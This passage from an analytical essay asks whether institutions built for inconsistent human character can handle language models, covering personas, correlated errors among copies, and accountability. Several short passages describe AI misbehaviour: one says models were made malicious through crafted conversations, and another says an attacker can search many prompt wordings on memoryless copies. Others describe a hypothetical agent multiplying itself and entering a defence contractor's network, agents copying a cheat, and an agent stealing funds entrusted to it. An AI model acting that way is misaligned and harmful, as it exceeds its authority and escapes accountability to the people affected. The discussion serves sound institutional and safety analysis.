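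Fehr and Gächter suggest that some people are selfish, some cooperate if others do, and some will pay to punish those who don't. Without punishment, people can respond to a selfish member only by ceasing to contribute themselves. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the usual decline in contributions to people who follow others' example but prefer to give slightly less than others do. Punishment gives selfish members a reason to contribute, which in turn gives conditional cooperators a reason to do so. Not everyone has to be virtuous for this to work, but enough people must be reliably willing to punish.

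It isn't clear why this punishment worked when the Haifa fine failed. The punishment was often much harsher than the fine. A student in a stable group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. The punishment also came from the people who had lost out, so it was hard to mistake for a price.

Higher contributions don't always leave a group better off, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game with 7,100 participants in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025). In a second wave, run to check the first results, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of what players had. But it lowered a standardised measure of earnings by 5.5% on average, a drop that chance could just about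 explain. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss in one setting to a 29% gain in another. Whether players could talk to one another best predicted how well punishment worked.

### Shared forests, fisheries and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that face this problem outside the laboratory. Anyone who shares a forest or an irrigation canal gains by taking more than a fair share. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed such resources successfully for a very long time, although many scholars had thought that only private ownership or government control could prevent ruin. She identified eight principles that these communities tended to follow.

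Two of Ostrom's eight principles concern monitoring and penalties. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start small and grow if the offence is serious or repeated. None of the eight requires a community to select virtuous members. Ostrom assumed that users were "fallible, norm-adopting individuals" whose choices depend on circumstances.

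*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against later research. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each feature, counting only cases with enough information to tell.

| | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
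| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties increase with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

The differences are large, but some of them may reflect how researchers described the cases, since someone writing about a thriving fishery has more reason to look for good rules. Researchers can also mistake an effect for a cause. In one study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already degraded.

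Penalties also aren't always necessary. In a district of Zimbabwe that Cox and colleagues discuss, villagers preferred to spend time reaching agreement about water rather than setting up and imposing penalties. They already relied on one another through family, churches and savings clubs. Someone who took too much water would presumably have had to face the same people at church, which is an informal kind of monitoring.

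### Selecting people and changing the situation

Institutions can use weak consistency in people's behavior by averaging over a long record or many people. A shop owner who has just hired one cashier can do neither, and is better off counting the till than relying on a judgment of the cashier's character.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, allowing punishment raised the average contribution in stable groups from 7.5 tokens to 17.0, without selecting participants. By a rough estimate, selection without punishment would have raised it only to about 11, even if the organiser had admitted just the top tenth of scorers on a test that predicted contributions as well as integrity tests predict job performance.

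The calculation probably understates what selection can do in a group, because it treats each person's behaviour as independent of the others'. Conditional cooperators might keep contributing among other generous people when they would otherwise have given up, so selection would improve the situation as well as the people in it.

Character may also matter more where there are few rules. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2008) had fishers from a Brazilian lake that was open to anyone play a public-goods game, then looked at their nets. Those who contributed more used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape to grow and breed.

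## Whether models differ from people in kind or in degree

Institutions cope with people's weak consistency by keeping records, dealing with many people at once and changing the situation. Whether these methods will work for language models depends on how models differ from people.

A difference of degree is a different value on the same measure. If a new label changes people's gifts by $1 and a model's by $3, the model is three times as malleable, and an institution may only need more of the checks it already has. With a difference of kind, either the measure no longer applies or the same value has a different cause. A thermometer can read 39°C because a child has a fever or because the child held it against a radiator, but only the feverish child is likely to produce the same reading an hour later. A difference in cause matters to an institution when it changes the prediction, as it does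 here.

### What counts as the person

Before comparing models with people, we have to decide what in a model corresponds to a person. It could be the weights (the model's parameters), the weights together with a system prompt, a persona, or a single conversation. The choice can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, two models divide 100 units of money in two situations, and the entries are the amounts they give away.

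| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, generous persona | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Model A, selfish persona | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B, generous persona | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Model B, selfish persona | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The eight gifts average 27, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 3,912. If each model counts as a person, there are two persons, whose gifts average 26 and 28. Both averages are 1 away from 27, so each gift adds 1² to the variation between persons, which makes 8, or 0.2% of the total. If each pairing of a model with a persona counts as a person, there are four persons, whose gifts average 48, 4, 50 and 6. The variation between persons is then 3,880, or 99.2% of the total.

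A researcher who counts the persona as part of the situation could report from these eight numbers that models have almost no character, while one who counts it as part of the person could report from the same numbers that character accounts for nearly all the variation. Real data can look much the same. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the assigned persona accounted for nearly all the variation in self-ratings and the model for almost none.

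Treating each conversation as a person doesn't help if it contains only one gift, because we then observe each person only once and can't separate character from chance. The study of hurried seminarians had the same problem.

Philosophers disagree about the right unit too. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate because successive steps of a conversation may run on servers in different states, and one chip may process several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer the model as it runs in one conversation, and argue that personas may divide it further. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, whereas *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026)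 argues that such characters are real. *The Pando Problem* compares the puzzle to Pando, a grove of aspens with a single root system, which we can count as one tree or as thousands.

Beckmann and Butlin support their choice with an example of planning. Asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", Claude represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the next line. If another model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit" instead.

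This is a reasonable way to look for minds, but a bank choosing a model needs to know what it can keep unchanged and expect to behave the same way next month. The best unit for that purpose is the whole **configuration**, meaning the weights, system prompt, tools, memory and settings such as temperature. A conversation ends before anyone can use its record, and the weights alone leave out the persona. Model A's results average 26, but none of them is close to 26.

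### The case for a difference of degree

The same change in a situation often shifts people and models in the same direction. Both tend to choose the default option, and describing a game as competition made both people and GPT-4 less cooperative. Montero-Porras and colleagues describe the framing effects in that game as qualitatively similar to those in people. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4 cooperating less when it had a joint enemy, but people's reactions also vary between experiments.

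Models also have something like individuality. Kriegmair and Wulff found it in word ratings, using the same statistical method that psychologists use on people. They also cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which a program correctly identified a text's model 97% of the time, even after paraphrasing. The program relied mainly on style, which is weaker evidence of character.

Some regular users think they recognise a model's character as well as its style. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares this to recognising David Gilmour's sound in an unfamiliar guitar solo. Another model can imitate Claude, just as another guitarist can imitate Gilmour, so recognising the character doesn't show which model wrote the answer. Loi proposes a test in which people judge unfamiliar answers without seeing the brand or the model's favourite phrases. No one has run this test yet, so users may only be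 recognising a stereotype.

Models may differ from people in kind because they learned from human writing and may reproduce people's reactions without sharing the causes. Predictions about an imitation might be right for years and then fail as soon as it meets a case with nothing to imitate. But people also learn how to behave by watching others, so learning from people doesn't by itself make the cause different. Reactions that no human norm could explain, such as Gemini's generosity with "BTC" but not "Bitcoin", are better evidence of a different cause.

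A narrower weakness of the evidence of individuality is that it only shows differences among ten models, while millions of users may be talking to copies of one of them.

### Identity set by text

One argument that models differ from people in kind is that text can easily change a model's character. For example, adding the word "selfish" to a prompt roughly halved the amount Llama 3.1 gave away.

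People change with their roles too. Harry and Feng draw on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who describe people as belonging to several social categories, each with its own norms. A woman may be formal as an employee in a meeting and relaxed as a friend at dinner. She learned most of these norms from her culture, so her character also depends on words and examples she didn't choose.

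Beckmann and Butlin strengthen this reply by arguing that many roles are shallow. In work they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, much as an actor playing a poisoner doesn't poison anyone. But when researchers induced the character more deeply, the model stopped refusing. Other researchers have made models broadly malicious through carefully built conversations alone, whereas the personality of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, changed after an iron rod passed through his brain.

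An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows part of how such a character persists. They used a conversation that had gradually led the model Qwen 3 to speak as if it were conscious. Asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. When they altered the internal states stored from its earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model in all ten. The stored states therefore help sustain the character, along with the visible text. But the model had computed those states from the text, and would compute nearly the same ones if it processed the text again, so whoever controls the text still has great control over the character.

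Human roles and cultures answer much of this argument, but they don't explain how the same weights can serve one customer as a generous character and another as a selfish one at the same moment. We can't usefully say how generous Model A is until we name the persona. A measure of generosity still applies to a configuration of the model, but not to the weights alone.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

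Copies of a model also tend to be wrong together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of two copies of the same model correlated at .68 on average over 50 questions, compared with .40 for two different models. If errors correlate at *r*, the number of independent forecasters that *n* copies are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at .68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million would be equivalent to less than 1.5. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single copy, which got 70.2%.

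People who read the same newspapers or trained at the same school also make the same mistakes, so correlated errors aren't unique to models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we examine.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) shows why the human baseline matters. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at .74 to .82. But each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% and 40% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. To find out whether models are unusually alike, we would need people's errors on the same questions.

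The errors that different models share seem to set them apart from people in degree. Copies of one configuration differ from people more. A thousand such copies have no lasting rank order, and if one is more honest than another today, that is due to chance or to what it has just read. Cross-situational consistency, the central measure of the person-situation debate, therefore doesn't apply among them, however reliably they all behave.

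### Memory, replacement and control

A model without a memory feature forgets each conversation, but it can still have dispositions, just as people with severe amnesia can still be patient or irritable. Forgetting does prevent it from learning from experience. According to earlier work that Montero-Porras and colleagues cite, when people play a shared-resource game repeatedly, the effect of a default fades after the experimenter removes the default. A fresh copy of a model always plays as if it were the first round. Developers can add a memory, so this difference isn't permanent.

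A company can also replace one model with another, or one character with another, in less time than it takes to interview a job applicant. Firms replace people too, so the difference here is mainly in how much time and money replacement takes.

Control of the situation is harder to classify. A deployer writes the system prompt, chooses the options and decides what the model can see. Employers and experimenters also control people's situations, sometimes skilfully, as Milgram did. But Milgram needed new participants for every version of his experiment, and they differed from one another. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can try a thousand wordings on fresh copies with no memory of the other attempts, then use the most effective wording on the copy they are targeting. Someone who wants to protect the model can search for the same weakness first.

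*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) starts from Aristotle's view that virtue involves feeling and acting at the right times and for the right reasons. On this view, a model that keeps promises might still lack the character of an honest person. The paper also cites Vallor and Vierkant, who argue that responsibility becomes doubtful when a system lacks the vulnerability that makes people accountable. This may well be a difference of kind, but a model can keep promises predictably without having feelings. The missing vulnerability matters more, because many institutions depend on penalties.

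### Why "more malleable" is too simple

A model can be more malleable than a person in one respect and less malleable in another, so it can be misleading to describe models as like people but more malleable. In the invented example, changing the persona changes the model's gift by 44 units, and changing the situation changes it by 4. Suppose a person's gift changes by 5 units when someone reminds them of their job, and by 20 depending on whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger. The model would then be far more sensitive than the person to a change of role and far less sensitive to a change of situation.

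Real models have been both more and less changeable than people. They followed random suggestions much more often than people did, but Harry and Feng's fixed personas varied too little between situations. Even when the prompt named the community, the share of variation between the simulated people was above the usual human range for every trait, from 60% for neuroticism to 89% for agreeableness. Harry and Feng also cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers varied much less than real ones. However, Han and colleagues found that the same personality prompt led to different behaviour in four kinds of conversation.

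Harry and colleagues found a similar contrast. Language models barely distinguished between users' psychological profiles, but reward models, which score answers during training, scored an identical answer differently when the profile changed. The same vulnerable user's profile raised the score in one reward model and lowered it in another.

Perhaps models give too much weight to what a prompt states and too little to what it only implies. A suggested option or a persona is explicit, while the name of an online community only implies how people behave there. This would explain both the overreaction and the rigidity, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A researcher could give a model a persona and either just name a situation or also spell out its expectations, then see whether the persona has less influence when the expectations are spelled out.

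### Which institutional assumptions hold for models

Laws and constitutions rest on several assumptions about people. Some of these assumptions could become true of models if a provider fixed a model's configuration for a stated period and disclosed it.

| Assumption about people | Model without a fixed configuration | Model with a fixed, disclosed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| The individual stays the same over time | Not guaranteed | Holds until the next version |
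| Others can find whoever acted | Not guaranteed | Holds if every action carries an identifier |
| Whoever acts bears the penalty | Fails | Still fails, but an owner can bear it |
| A new identity is costly | Fails | Holds only if the record follows the owner |
| Different offices have different holders | Fails for copies | Disclosure reveals the problem but doesn't solve it |
| Officials defend their own powers | Depends on the prompt | Needs testing |

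Judging a disposition assumes that the individual stays the same over time, but a provider can update a model, or switch between models within one conversation, and the customer may not notice. Keeping the configuration fixed solves this problem and gives models an advantage over people. Testers can run the same model ten thousand times, which an employer can't do with an applicant. One copy's record also applies to every copy in the same configuration, while one cashier's references don't apply to another cashier.

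However, the record is useful only for situations like those it covers. Shaw and colleagues point out that many moral tests assume models have stable values, and Montero-Porras and colleagues warn that auditing a model without the surrounding prompt is not enough. Rules such as the five-year period for citizenship also assume that character changes gradually. A new version of a model may differ from the old one overnight, so it makes more sense to count a model's record from its last change than to require a fixed number of years.

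**Others can find whoever acted.** In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone asking an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of them connects to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. They call tying each action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and compare it to banks' checks on their customers. A fixed configuration with a registered owner makes this feasible if every action carries its identifier.

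An institution has to decide how to count copies. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulated sixteen service providers and an exact copy of each one's planning software under three sets of rules. Under one, the copy was a new supplier that took on duties and earned its own pay. Under another, it was the original's successor. All 64 tasks got done under each set of rules, so the technology alone didn't determine who existed, who owed the work or who got paid.

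The assumption that whoever acts bears the penalty fails for models, because a model loses nothing that we know it to value when a court fines its owner or a company shuts it down. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that AI systems that plan ahead will avoid penalties that build up with repeated offences, but this requires an agent that carries its record forward and cares about its future. An announced penalty can still work as a cue. Fewer of Vaid's agents copied a cheat after reading that a teammate had been penalized for it, though most still did.

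Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, and lose them in court. They expect the AIs to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's resources. They also expect that companies that choose badly will fail. The proposal gives courts an entity to fine, but its effect on the AIs depends on their having lasting goals. An agent that gets its goals from a system prompt written that morning may have no lasting goals. The company could also replace its model overnight, so its past conduct would be a poor guide to its future.

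*Tempting the Agent* (2026) weighs what an agent could gain by stealing money entrusted to it against the cost of building a new reputation. An agent holding $500 for a client would lose by taking the money if an equally good reputation under a new name cost $2,000, but would come out $400 ahead if it cost $100. Disclosing the agent's old configuration doesn't change this if its operator can start again under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses ways to raise the cost of starting again, such as permanently recording who created each agent and letting new agents inherit their creator's reputation. Like disqualifying company directors, these measures could make the record follow a human.

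Madison's checks require different offices to have different holders, so they fail if one model secretly runs all three branches, even under separate names. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that agents that look distinct may share the same model and the same errors. In the earlier example of 101 independent senators, each with a .6 probability of following private interest, the selfish side won 98% of the time. If all 101 are copies that vote alike, it wins 60% of the time. When the probability is .4, replacing independent senators with copies raises the selfish side's chance of winning from 2% to 40%. Hamilton's confidence that nobody could corrupt the whole Senate would also be misplaced, because an argument that won over one copy would probably win over the rest.

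Job applicants lose a similar protection if every employer uses the same model, since the same mistake can get them rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgments would.

Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than it seems to. Models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. An institution that wants one model to check another should measure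 how often both fail on the same cases, and keep some human checkers whose errors differ from those of both models.

Madison could rely on officials' ambition to make them defend their own powers because he didn't have to create it. A deployer can tell a model to guard its department's budget, but anyone who can edit the prompt can remove that instruction, perhaps including the official it was meant to restrain. Locking the prompt prevents this, but only tests under pressure from other agents would show whether the model keeps resisting them. Hume's maxim is easier to apply to models because it requires no knowledge of their character.
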